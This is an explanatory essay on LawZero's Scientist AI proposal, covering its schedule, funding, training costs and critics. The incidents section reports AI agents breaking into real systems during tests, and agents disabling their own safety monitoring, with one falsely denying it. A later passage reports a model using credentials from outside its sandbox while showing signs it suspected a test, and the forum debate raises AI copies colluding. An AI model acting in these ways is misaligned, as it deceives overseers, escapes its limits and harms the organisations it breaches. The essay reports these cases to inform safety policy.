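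Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. A single company can pause briefly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause its model training. But a lasting pause would require rival countries to reach an agreement and check on one another.

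A ban on agents is harder to verify than a limit on computing. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but the same chips can run a Predictor with a human reader or a Predictor in an automatic loop. To tell which is running, inspectors would have to see the software inside a rival's data centres, and the operator could change it after they left. A limit on computing is easier to verify, but it restricts Scientist AI along with all other AI.

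A treaty could combine the two by setting a low computing cap for everyone and a higher one for developers that accept permanent inspectors. Countries that wanted to keep their secrecy could settle for weaker AI. The largest Predictors would then be legal only where inspectors were watching the scaffold, but they would also be the most worth stealing.

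## Whether it can be ready before agents become too dangerous

Scientist AI can reduce the danger from AI agents only if a useful version is ready in time. Frontier developers release stronger agents every few months, and governments can't license a Predictor until someone has trained one.

### LawZero's schedule

In 2025, nobody knew when agents would become capable enough to escape human control, so Bengio and colleagues made a plan that didn't depend on the date. Under this plan, which they called "anytime preparedness", researchers would work on quick, modest projects and slow, ambitious ones at the same time, and use the best version available when agents became that capable. The quick project was the fine-tuned guardrail, and the slow one was the Predictor trained from scratch, partly on artificial examples generated by the system's own theories of the world. Bengio and colleagues admitted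 that weaker safety assurances might be all they could manage in time.

In April 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the work would not take a decade but would need a lot of engineering in "the coming year or two". Wiblin asked if LawZero could train a crude version within a year to show that the approach was possible, as GPT-1 had done for a new kind of language model in 2018. Bengio said that was exactly the plan. The safety proof probably wouldn't apply to the early versions, but he still wanted the theory to guide their design, for example by ruling out reinforcement learning.

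The theory paper followed in June. LawZero plans to show working products in 2027. The first will probably be a guardrail, since Be Giant gives that as the system's first job. LawZero does not seem to have announced a date for a full-scale Predictor trained from scratch. Bengio wants to use results from smaller models to persuade others to pay for the full-scale one.

LawZero obtained much of what it needs for this work only recently. Patriquin counted roughly 40 staff in July, and the executive director hoped to have 100 within a year. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. Canada and Germany promised support in September. Soltys reports in BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, that this support will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership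 in Canada. From September, LawZero has at most 15 months to hire people, set up the computers and finish a product before the end of 2027.

### What LawZero has built

Most of Scientist AI exists only as a specification.

| Part of the design | On paper | Built |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting of the training data | A list of requirements | No published system |
| Predictor trained from scratch | A training target and a conditional safety proof | No published model |
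| Guardrail fine-tuned from an existing model | A plan from 2025 | Early fine-tuning experiments, but no published tests on agents |
| Agent built from the Predictor | An outline in an interview | No published model |

LawZero's research page lists one experiment, on existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers switched off parts of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so a model might be able to detect that someone is training it. This result is useful to know about current models, but it is not a component of Scientist AI.

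In the theory paper, Bengio and colleagues leave some tasks to future work. The most important one for the schedule is finding an efficient way to approximate the Bayesian posterior with well-calibrated uncertainty, because the Predictor can't be built without it.

Testing the safety claim could take longer still. Bengio and colleagues suggest training Predictors from many random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. If one Predictor in 1,000 were dangerous, even a perfect search of 100 Predictors would find none 90% of the time, and each of the 100 would need its own training run. A regulator who insisted on proof might have to wait for better theory as well as more experiments.

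### The incidents of 2026

Meanwhile, agents have begun to cause the kind of trouble Bengio warned about. The best-known case is the swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister, however, called the direct effects minor.

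Other developers had similar problems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

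On 11 September, Bengio argued that an agent trained by trial and error searches for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and that a larger model trained for longer searches better. He therefore predicts what stronger agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. For instance, such agents would cooperate whenever their goals overlapped, even if nobody had asked them to. He concludes that misbehaviour could keep getting worse as capabilities grow, unless developers change the principles by which they train their models.

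Developers can apparently reduce some misbehaviour while making models more capable, which is some evidence against Bengio's prediction. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, but its more capable successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in only 3.1%. However, suspicions of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, so it may behave worse when it does not detect a test. The test also measured how often the model broke the rules, whereas Bengio's prediction is about how serious the violations become.

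### Whether "before" is still the right word

In September, Bengio told AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI and needs safeguards like those on nuclear weapons (BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). By late November, he was describing a danger still ahead (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

Both descriptions are reasonable. Agents can already break into an organization against their developer's wishes, so Scientist AI is too late to prevent the first such incidents. But nobody seems to have reported an agent that people were permanently unable to stop, so Scientist AI could still be ready before a loss of control. The Australian government took three months to hear about the Medicare breach, though, which suggests that people might not notice a loss of control when it happens.

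There may also be no single deadline. Suppose agents carry a 5% chance of catastrophe each year for ten years, or about 40% in total, and Scientist AI would halve the yearly risk. If it were ready at the start, the total would fall to 22%. If it arrived four years late, the total would still fall to 30%, giving more than half of the possible benefit. But it would be no use if the catastrophe happened during those four years.

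### Forecasts from late 2026

Informed people disagree by a decade or more about how quickly AI will advance. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

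The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040. He also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that even AI experts had expected too little progress. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Still, a model can excel at mathematics without being able to escape human control, so these dates are only a rough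 guide to when agents will become too dangerous.

LawZero can't safely plan around the median forecast. If a full-scale Predictor were ready in 2030, it would arrive ten years before Erdil's median date, but by Erdil's numbers there would still be a one-in-five chance that AI had already overtaken every human expert.

### Ten points behind

Scientist AI also has to keep up with agents that are still improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Scientist AI has no score, so what follows is only an illustration. If it were 10 points behind the best agent:

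lag = 10 points ÷ 14 points per year ≈ 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months

If both systems improved by 14 points a year, the gap would stay at 10 points. If Scientist AI improved by 20 points a year, it would catch up in 20 months, and the agent would have gained another 23 points by then. To work that fast, LawZero might need to use coding agents, as the frontier developers do. But Bengio has asked developers not to let untrusted AI design its successors, so LawZero would have to carefully check what those agents wrote.

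A short halt by the leader would close little of the gap. In a six-week halt, the leader would forgo about 1.6 points of progress, which would reduce the gap from 10 points to 8.4. Closing it completely would take about 37 weeks. A single strong release can widen the gap by much more than a six-week halt narrows it. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken more than four months.

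Even 1.6 points is probably too high for the halt Anthropic has announced. The company is postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. At 14 points a year, that is about a tenth of a point.

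LawZero would need about 150 delays like this one to gain a year. An effect this small is plausible because most of the work continues. Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Researchers can keep looking for such improvements during the delay and use them in January. Other developers aren't stopping either, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Anthropic's best model on the index.

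Fine-tuning is faster because the guardrail starts with the abilities of an existing model. Suppose LawZero takes a model that is six months behind the best agent and spends four months fine-tuning and testing it. The guardrail will then be ten months behind, however fast the frontier moves, which is a gap of about 12 points. A developer could do better by fine-tuning its own newest model and not releasing the agent until the guardrail was ready. The agent and guardrail would then start with the same abilities, but every release would come four months later.

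### A different deadline for each role

Each role has its own deadline, because a finished system needs time to take effect:

time to spare = date agents escape control − date the system is ready − time it needs to take effect

A company could install a guardrail within months. A research tool has to be ready years before the danger, since scientists still have to do the research and developers have to use the results. A replacement needs the most time, because someone has to train a full-scale system and the industry then has to give up its agents. All the dates in this table are invented and refer to the start of the year:

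| Role | Ready | Time to take effect | Agents escape control in 2030 | In 2040 | In 2033, after a three-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guardrail | 2028 | 6 months | 1.5 years to spare | 11.5 years to spare | 4.5 years to spare |
| Research tool | 2029 | 5 years | 4 years late | 6 years to spare | 1 year late |
| Full replacement | 2030 | 5 years | 5 years late | 5 years to spare | 2 years late |

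If agents escape control in 2030, only the guardrail would be ready in time. It would be the weak version, without the mathematical guarantee, and it would have to keep up with the agents it checks as they improve. There would be time to get Scientist AI ready for every role if agents escape control in 2040.

A pause gives each role three more years if work on Scientist AI continues. If the pause also banned large training runs for Predictors, the full replacement would be delayed by the same three years and gain nothing. A pause that specifically restricted agents would help the replacement more, because customers would have to switch. If that cut the time needed to replace agents from five years to one, the replacement would have two years to spare.

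A pause would also set a new deadline, because Scientist AI can serve as the permitted technology only while the restrictions last. If a three-year pause began in 2027, it would end just as the full-scale system in this example was ready. Governments would have to extend the pause or let the public rely on weaker systems for most of its length.

### Whether a late project is worth trying

In his summary of the interview, Wiblin notes that critics think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because frontier capabilities advance so quickly and cost so much to match. Bengio admits he can't guarantee success, but he considers even a 1% chance that everyone dies unacceptable. He sees no better path and thinks it would be "irrational not to give it a shot".

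High stakes alone don't justify the project, because they apply equally to every other way of preventing the same catastrophe. It has to reduce the risk more than other uses of the same engineers and money, such as improving ordinary monitors or paying for independent testing. Wiblin made a version of this objection. If patching current systems cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, that would remove 40 percentage points of risk and leave only ten for even a perfect alternative to remove. Bengio replied that going from 10% to zero is infinitely better on a logarithmic scale. That is true, but the expected number of deaths depends on the probability, not on its logarithm.

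His better argument is that society shouldn't put all its resources into one approach. Suppose 1,000 people working on patches would bring the risk down to 10%, while 900 would bring it down to 10.5%, because the last 100 mostly repeat what others have done. Moving those 100 to Scientist AI would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 5% chance of removing the remaining risk. If each of its four conditions (that it works, that developers adopt it, that it covers the dangerous ones and that it arrives in time) had an independent 50% chance, there would be about a 6% chance of meeting all four. The total risk would then be 9.8%, slightly lower than if everyone had worked on patches.

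The result depends heavily on how much those last 100 people would otherwise contribute. If they were as productive as the average person working on patches, moving them would raise the risk to 14%, and Scientist AI would need a 29% chance of success to make up for it. A small project therefore has a much better case than one that takes a large share of the field. LawZero plans to add only 60 people, growing from 40 to 100, but the best research engineers are unlikely to be doing redundant work elsewhere.

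People who could work on Scientist AI could campaign for a pause instead. In the table, a three-year pause helps every role, while more engineers might bring the guardrail forward by only a few months. But a campaign may fail, and few engineers would be as useful in negotiations as in a laboratory. Bengio divides his time between research on Scientist AI and policy. He is harder to replace than an engineer, because few other people can both lead the research and get governments to listen.

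Bengio has urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. If they joined LawZero, they would make the same trade as the 100 people in the example. If they left safety work altogether, the companies would lose their help with patches without any benefit to Scientist AI.

The anytime plan improves the odds because the project can do some good without completing every step. A fine-tuned guardrail that prevented a few serious accidents in 2028 would be worth having even if the full Predictor never arrived. Bengio also hopes an early guardrail would slow the growth of the danger enough to give LawZero more time. But it could have the opposite effect if companies treated it as a reason to release agents they would otherwise have held back.

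## Whether public and charitable money can build it at full scale

Donors have given LawZero about $35 million, and Canada and Germany have promised up to $210 million more. According to Wiblin, Bengio expects a Scientist AI as large as the leading companies' models to cost billions. LawZero can already pay for smaller experiments, so it mainly lacks money for the full-scale Predictor.

### What LawZero has raised

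LawZero started in June 2025 with $30 million and more than 15 researchers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) names among the backers Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and a philanthropic organization of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Fortune (2025) adds the Future of Life Institute and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

In August 2025, the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero did not disclose the amount (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*), but it put its new total at over $35 million (LawZero, 2025), so the grant was probably about $5 million or less.

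Eight months later, in April 2026, the total was still about $35 million. By then LawZero was looking to governments for money. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said in February that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). Nvidia donated computing power in July, but LawZero did not say how much.

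On 16 September, Canada and Germany announced 300 million Canadian dollars for LawZero. LawZero (2026) calls this a commitment of "up to" that amount, so the governments may pay less. AFP (2026) reports in *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben* that Germany will cover half, and that its share will support research at LawZero's new German site.

Some of the reported totals differ only because of currency. At about 0.7 US dollars to the Canadian dollar, C$300 million is about $210 million, which fits the "more than $200 million" that Bengio mentioned in October. The $30 million from the launch is a little over C$40 million. Amounts here are in US dollars unless marked.

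In April, Bengio hoped to reach hundreds of millions in funding with government help, and the money promised in September brings him to the lower end of that range. He wrote in October that LawZero has a plan to secure billions more.

### The price of one training run

The computing for a training run costs:

number of operations ÷ operations per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

A run of 10^26 operations, on chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million. LawZero would need 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. With 2,000 chips, the run would take four years.

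The first input looks reasonable for a frontier model. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. But LawZero does not have Anthropic's algorithms. If its training were half as efficient, it would need 2 × 10^26 operations and pay $280 million for the same result.

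The chip speed is a fair assumption too. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, can in theory do about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that maximum is realistic. Newer chips are faster but cost more to rent. The rental price is the least certain input, because it rises when many companies want chips at once. At $4 per chip-hour, the run would again cost $280 million.

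On these figures, the Canadian and German money would cover the computing for one frontier-scale training run. Bengio's estimate of billions is still plausible, because a developer has to pay for much more than the final run.

### From $140 million to $1 billion

Here is an invented three-year budget for a full-scale Predictor:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 10^26 operations | $140 million |
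| Trial and failed runs | Three times the computing of the final run | $420 million |
| Staff | 300 people at $300,000 a year each | $270 million |
| Data | Licences, sorting and checking | $50 million |
| Running the finished system | 5,000 chips for a year | $90 million |
| Total | | $970 million |

The total is about seven times the cost of the final run. Trial runs are the largest expense because engineers have to find settings that work at each size before they commit money to the final run. They would probably need more trials for a new training objective than for one that companies have refined for years.

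Sorting the data might take little computing. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token it reads, so a model with 30 billion parameters could read 20 trillion tokens with about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, around 1% of the final run. Writing a label for each statement would take more computing, and people would have to check samples of the labels. LawZero has not published a sorting method, so the total could be much larger.

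If the final run and the trials each needed three times as much computing, the total would rise to $2.1 billion. Kaplan's figure suggests that LawZero could stay near the lower end of Bengio's "billions" if its algorithms are good enough.

Public and charitable funders could not afford to test the safety claim at full scale. Searching for dangerous Predictors by training 100 of them would cost $14 billion in final runs alone. The same test would cost about $8.3 million with small models of 10 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so each run would need 6 × 10^22 operations and cost about $83,000.

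The September money would be enough to build a model of intermediate size. A staff of 100 would cost $90 million over three years at the same salaries, leaving $120 million of the $210 million for computing. That would pay for the 100 small Predictors and for a demonstration model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, including its trial runs. Outsiders have estimated that OpenAI used about that much computation to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. With the better algorithms now available, the demonstration model could be considerably more capable than GPT-4, though still well behind the best agents. I think the demonstration model is the most useful thing LawZero could buy with its present funding, because a good result would make it much easier to ask for the rest of the money.

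### What philanthropists and computing programmes could add

LawZero would need about $725 million on top of its present funding, or 20 times what donors have given so far, to meet the invented budget. Even large private gifts are small by comparison. On the day of the Canadian and German announcement, the Berlin investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years to reduce the risks of advanced AI, according to the press release *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026). If LawZero received all of it, it would pay for less than half of one final run.

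Donors ask for little in return, so philanthropy suits early research, when researchers can't promise a product. The Gates Foundation's grant, for example, supports benchmarks and algorithms that LawZero needs anyway, and the foundation may also benefit if Scientist AI helps with drug discovery.

Governments have more money but usually divide it among many recipients. Canada's C$300 million AI Compute Access Fund helps small and medium-sized companies pay for computing. In May, the Government of Canada (2026) announced C$66 million for 44 projects, an average of C$1.5 million each. At $2 per chip-hour, the average grant buys less than 1% of the computing for a frontier-scale run, far too little to train a full-scale Predictor.

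LawZero's grant is already exceptionally large. Canada's half of it, up to C$150 million, equals half of the entire fund. By contrast, the Government of Canada (2025) announced C$1 million in July 2025 for a British-led alignment research project.

In return, governments want computers and jobs at home. Riehl reports that LawZero will set up dedicated computing in Canada with two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. Solomon said the investment would ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". A Montreal nonprofit can easily accept these conditions, although they could raise its costs if computing is cheaper elsewhere.

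Public investments may also buy less independence than ministers hope. In October, Germany announced a deal to bring in more Nvidia chips, reportedly worth hundreds of millions. Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, consider such cooperation sensible but no substitute for Europe's own hardware and software. LawZero's Canadian computers will probably also depend on American chips, whose export the US government could restrict.

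### A larger coalition or a company

If ten countries each gave €100 million, the amount Germany has promised, they would cover the hypothetical budget. Canada and Germany have shown how such a coalition might begin. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation, and the money followed in September. Solomon said that no country could take on such a project alone.

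Canada and the European Union also have reasons to support LawZero that are unrelated to AI safety. AFP notes that both are turning to other allies because of Donald Trump's unpredictable trade and foreign policy. This makes it easier for LawZero to raise money, but LawZero could lose that support if relations with Washington improved or if another project offered more domestic jobs.

Each member of a larger coalition would probably want part of the work, as Germany does. The European Space Agency has long had this problem, because its members expect contracts roughly in proportion to what they pay. The coalition could divide the research among ten offices, but ten small data centres would be a poor way to train one large model. The members would have to agree on a single main site for training and on who controls the trained model's weights.

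LawZero says it chose to be a nonprofit to protect its work from market and government pressure. Yet governments could soon provide 86% of its money. If either Canada or Germany withdrew after an election, LawZero would lose about 43% of its funding. More contributors would make it less dependent on any one government. The governments could also agree to pay in instalments tied to published technical results, so that a minister could not easily stop payments over a political disagreement.

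A frontier company could pay for the whole project. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 billion in less than six days. A company could also contribute engineers and tested training software, which money can't quickly buy. If their help cut the computing used for trial runs from three times that of the final run to the same amount as the final run, the project would save $280 million.

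The company would expect a product in return. It might ask for exclusive use of the Predictor, or for the right to train it further with reinforcement learning if customers found it clumsy. LawZero should refuse to allow that training for anything sold as Scientist AI. It could more easily accept a period of exclusive commercial use, as long as outside researchers could still inspect the model.

Public and private money can also be combined. In 2024 Canada committed C$240 million to Cohere to help it attract private investors for a new data centre (Government of Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere*, 2024). The grant covered a third of a C$725 million project (Government of Canada, 2025). LawZero is a nonprofit and can't sell shares as Cohere can, so it would have to offer private partners a licence or a service contract, or set up a profit-making subsidiary. OpenAI,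 which also began as a nonprofit, set up such a subsidiary in 2019 to pay for computing, and commercial pressure has shaped its decisions ever since.

### Who would build it

LawZero also needs people who can run a training job on tens of thousands of chips. Many people with this experience work for frontier developers, which can offer them shares and far more computing power. LawZero's executive director told Patriquin that its staff of about 40 could eventually grow to well over 300.

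In October, Bengio asked researchers at those companies to leave if safety is their priority. He argued that their safety work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship, and that it is not slowing the race enough. For example, a team that finds a quick way to suppress one dangerous behaviour may help its employer release a model whose other faults nobody has fixed.

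Bengio also said that he played down the risks for years so that he could keep doing work he loved, and that he suspects others are doing the same. This is a good reason for employees to examine their motives, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to stay. Bengio has his own motive for wanting them to leave, since LawZero needs to hire.

Safety researchers who leave frontier companies have options other than LawZero. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. An evaluator like METR can put pressure on all of them at once, and it needs much less computing power than a developer.

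Bengio concedes that employees who stay at AI companies have more information and resources than outsiders. They can learn about a dangerous model before its release and object, and they can sometimes influence their employers. They could also try LawZero's training objective on a frontier model, which LawZero can't yet afford to do. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees signed the July letter on pacing AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response. The companies were also investigating incidents with their own models, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed. Both were reportedly still working on more powerful models.

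Whether someone should leave a frontier developer for LawZero depends on what they do. An engineer who has worked on very large training runs might be one of hundreds at the developer but one of a handful at LawZero. They could bring their skills, though not their employer's code or trade secrets. Someone with the authority to delay a release is probably more useful where they are, especially if their successor would be less cautious.

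LawZero plans to add about 60 people within a year, fewer than one for every 20 who signed the letter, so it does not need a mass departure to fill its posts. If all the signatories left, most would have to find other safety work, and the companies would have far fewer people willing to object from inside.

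## How researchers, companies and governments have responded

Canada and Germany have promised Scientist AI far more money than any private donor has. Some of the most detailed criticism has come from readers of LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, and its technical offshoot, the Alignment Forum. They reported no experiments, but some of their arguments anticipated limits that Bengio and colleagues later included in their 2026 proof.

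### The forum debate on the 2025 paper

When Bengio and colleagues announced their 2025 paper on LessWrong, one sympathetic commenter objected that they had distinguished too sharply between agents and other systems. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player, without any change to the model, if someone always plays the move it rates highest.

The commenter also doubted that the safeguards would hold for a superhuman system. One safeguard is to ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence. The commenter thought this would fail if AI systems colluded, for example if a copy that ignored its own influence still biased its answers to help another copy. Another safeguard is that the training target has only one correct solution. The commenter replied that several theories might fit all the data but give different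 answers about everything else, and that people might not notice a superintelligent system choosing between them.

The later work deals with only one of these objections. Fornasiere and colleagues want the Predictor to average over theories that fit the data equally well, so that it doesn't have to choose between them, although a network that only approximates this average could still favor one. The 2026 proof doesn't address collusion, because it excludes settings in which several Predictors interact.

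Another participant, who said the paper represented Bengio's views rather than their own, defended the approach. They argued that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, if those outcomes take a long time to arrive, and if the system interacts closely with the world. An extreme case would be a system trained on a company's share price, taking many actions per second over several years. In the participant's view, current language models are far from that extreme, and Scientist AI is near the opposite one, because its training score depends only on its outputs and not on their effects. The participant conceded that even this kind of training might produce an agent by accident, but thought it much less likely.

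The critic accepted that agency is a matter of degree and called the research direction promising, but expected agents to emerge more easily than the defender did. For example, a model that learns to predict deceptive agents might apply what it learned to its own behavior.

Someone else pointed out that a fair comparison has to hold ability fixed, not computing power. Suppose training on predictions produces a tenth as much agency per unit of computing as reinforcement learning does, but needs 20 times as much computing to find the same cancer drug. The predictor would be twice as agentic as the model trained by reinforcement learning. Nobody can measure agency in such units, but LawZero's planned experiments, which would compare models of the same size, would also have to compare models of the same ability.

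The same commenter said that people don't consider choosing networks at random until one fits the data to be safer than ordinary training. Bengio and colleagues later based their proof on nearly the opposite view, that dangerous Predictors are extremely rare among random networks.

Other commenters argued about whether acting on a system's advice turns it into an agent. One said that it does, even if people only run the experiments it suggests. The best reply was that an agent's answers, unlike an honest predictor's, depend on what people will do with them. Suppose an engineer will build a bridge only if an AI rates the design as safe. An agent with the goal of getting the bridge built will answer "safe". If the engineer instead decided to build only after the answer "unsafe", the agent would switch to "unsafe". The predictor would give the same answer in both cases.

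This distinction is useful, but it doesn't make every use of a predictor safe. One commenter asked what would happen if someone requested code for a robot and installed it. Even if the predictor had no goal, the code could still steer events toward a particular outcome. LawZero's proposed agent would raise the same problem, which the 2026 proof doesn't cover.

### "Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI"

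*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* is more pessimistic and concludes that the plan "is not doable". The post began as part of an application and was published to start a conversation about LawZero's ideas.

The first criticism is that success would bring back the alignment problems of agents, for example if the system's plan for curing cancer included building an agent. The writer links this to the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's case against tool AI, made more than ten years ago. The danger is real, but a person would still have to read the plan and build the agent, which leaves more chances to stop than if an AI did both.

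The second criticism is that LawZero's method of building the system falls short in practice and in theory. The writer's practical objection is that the best way to do science is to go looking for information, so LawZero will always be behind companies that let their AI explore. The theoretical objection comes from causal inference, the study of how to work out what causes what, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl pioneered. A correlation can have several explanations, and the writer argues that nobody can identify the right one without making causal assumptions or taking actions.

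Suppose half the population takes a vitamin, and a survey finds that 60% of those who take it are healthy, compared with 40% of those who don't. Under theory A, the vitamin causes the whole difference. Under theory B, it does nothing, and healthy people are simply more likely to buy it. Both theories fit the survey perfectly, even if it covers a billion people. But if everyone took the vitamin, 60% of the population would be healthy under theory A and only 50% under theory B. A Predictor that considered the theories equally likely would answer 55%, which accurately reflects its uncertainty but would be of little use to a health minister.

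The writer's claim that no amount of training data can solve this is too strong, because data can include the results of other people's actions. If researchers gave the vitamin to 1,000 people chosen at random, theory A would predict about 600 healthy people and theory B about 500, a difference far too large to be chance. Medical journals report many such trials, and people would run more of them in LawZero's research cycle, so the AI doesn't have to intervene in the world itself. The objection is stronger where nobody can run a safe trial, as with superintelligent agents.

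One reader replied that causal assumptions are easier to find than the post suggests, because causes generally come before effects and people are usually right when they describe one thing as causing another. A further reply was that a system relying on such descriptions would merely index existing knowledge, and that the order of events doesn't settle much about what causes what. The order would help somewhat with the vitamin if the survey recorded people's health before they started taking it. Researchers could then check whether those people were already healthier, though a third factor such as income could still mislead the researchers.

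The writer also objects that researchers have tried for decades to construct a formal language that maps onto reality. LawZero's current design avoids this problem because the Predictor scores statements in natural language. Finally, the writer warns that a model trained on human text may learn to play a malicious character. Contextualization is supposed to prevent that, but LawZero has not published a working version.

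Despite all this, the writer would like to see the short-term guardrail, a language model fine-tuned to suggest what might go wrong with a user's request. The writer also plans to adopt the idea of anytime preparedness. When another reader was less enthusiastic about these strengths, the writer admitted perhaps emphasising them for balance, but stood by them.

### Academic reactions

Academic work related to the proposal also focuses on the guardrail. Ball and colleagues, who include the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, proved limits on what outside filters can do. Zhao and colleagues tested prediction-based checks on ordinary language models, with mixed results. *AI Safety* includes the Predictor in a larger system of safeguards. This work shows serious interest from outside LawZero, but none of these researchers could test a complete Scientist AI because nobody has built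 one.

In January, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio's new research had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". This was months before he and his colleagues published the proof, and his optimism about his own research is weak evidence that it works.

### Donors, suppliers and possible users

Nvidia has donated computing power to LawZero, which it can do without adopting Scientist AI. A company adopts Scientist AI only if it trains a model by LawZero's method or puts LawZero's guardrail between its agents and the systems they can change. Nvidia can also support LawZero without having to predict which design will succeed, because it would sell chips to companies that build Predictors just as it does to companies that build agents.

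Riehl reports that LawZero's data-centre partners, Hypertec and 5C, will help with its research, but that doesn't mean they will use the result. The only evidence of Cohere's involvement is that LawZero hopes to work with it.

Bengio said in April that the frontier developers had hardly looked at his method. They do accept the general idea of a guardrail. Anthropic, for example, already has automatic checks on its coding agents, so LawZero would only have to persuade it that LawZero's monitor is better. OpenAI, Anthropic and LawZero all signed the Paris Call, but the declaration does not commit its signatories to a particular design.

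It is also early to expect customers, since a bank, for example, can't commit to a product without knowing what it will do. LawZero's vice-president told Patriquin that the organization still sees "multiple pathways" for how people will use its work.

Some business leaders object to Bengio's warnings. Patriquin reports in *They say Canada's AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem* that prominent figures in Canada's technology industry think negative views of AI are holding the country back. They do not necessarily object to Scientist AI, since an executive who considers talk of extinction absurd might still buy a guardrail that stops an agent from deleting customer records.

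### Governments that trust Bengio and governments that back his design

Governments and international bodies have often sought Bengio's advice on the risks of AI. He chaired the second International AI Safety Report and addressed the UN Security Council in September. He also joined the advisory board of a British-led alignment research project that Canada helped to fund, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. These roles show respect for his judgement, but a government that takes his warnings seriously may still prefer a solution other than Scientist AI.

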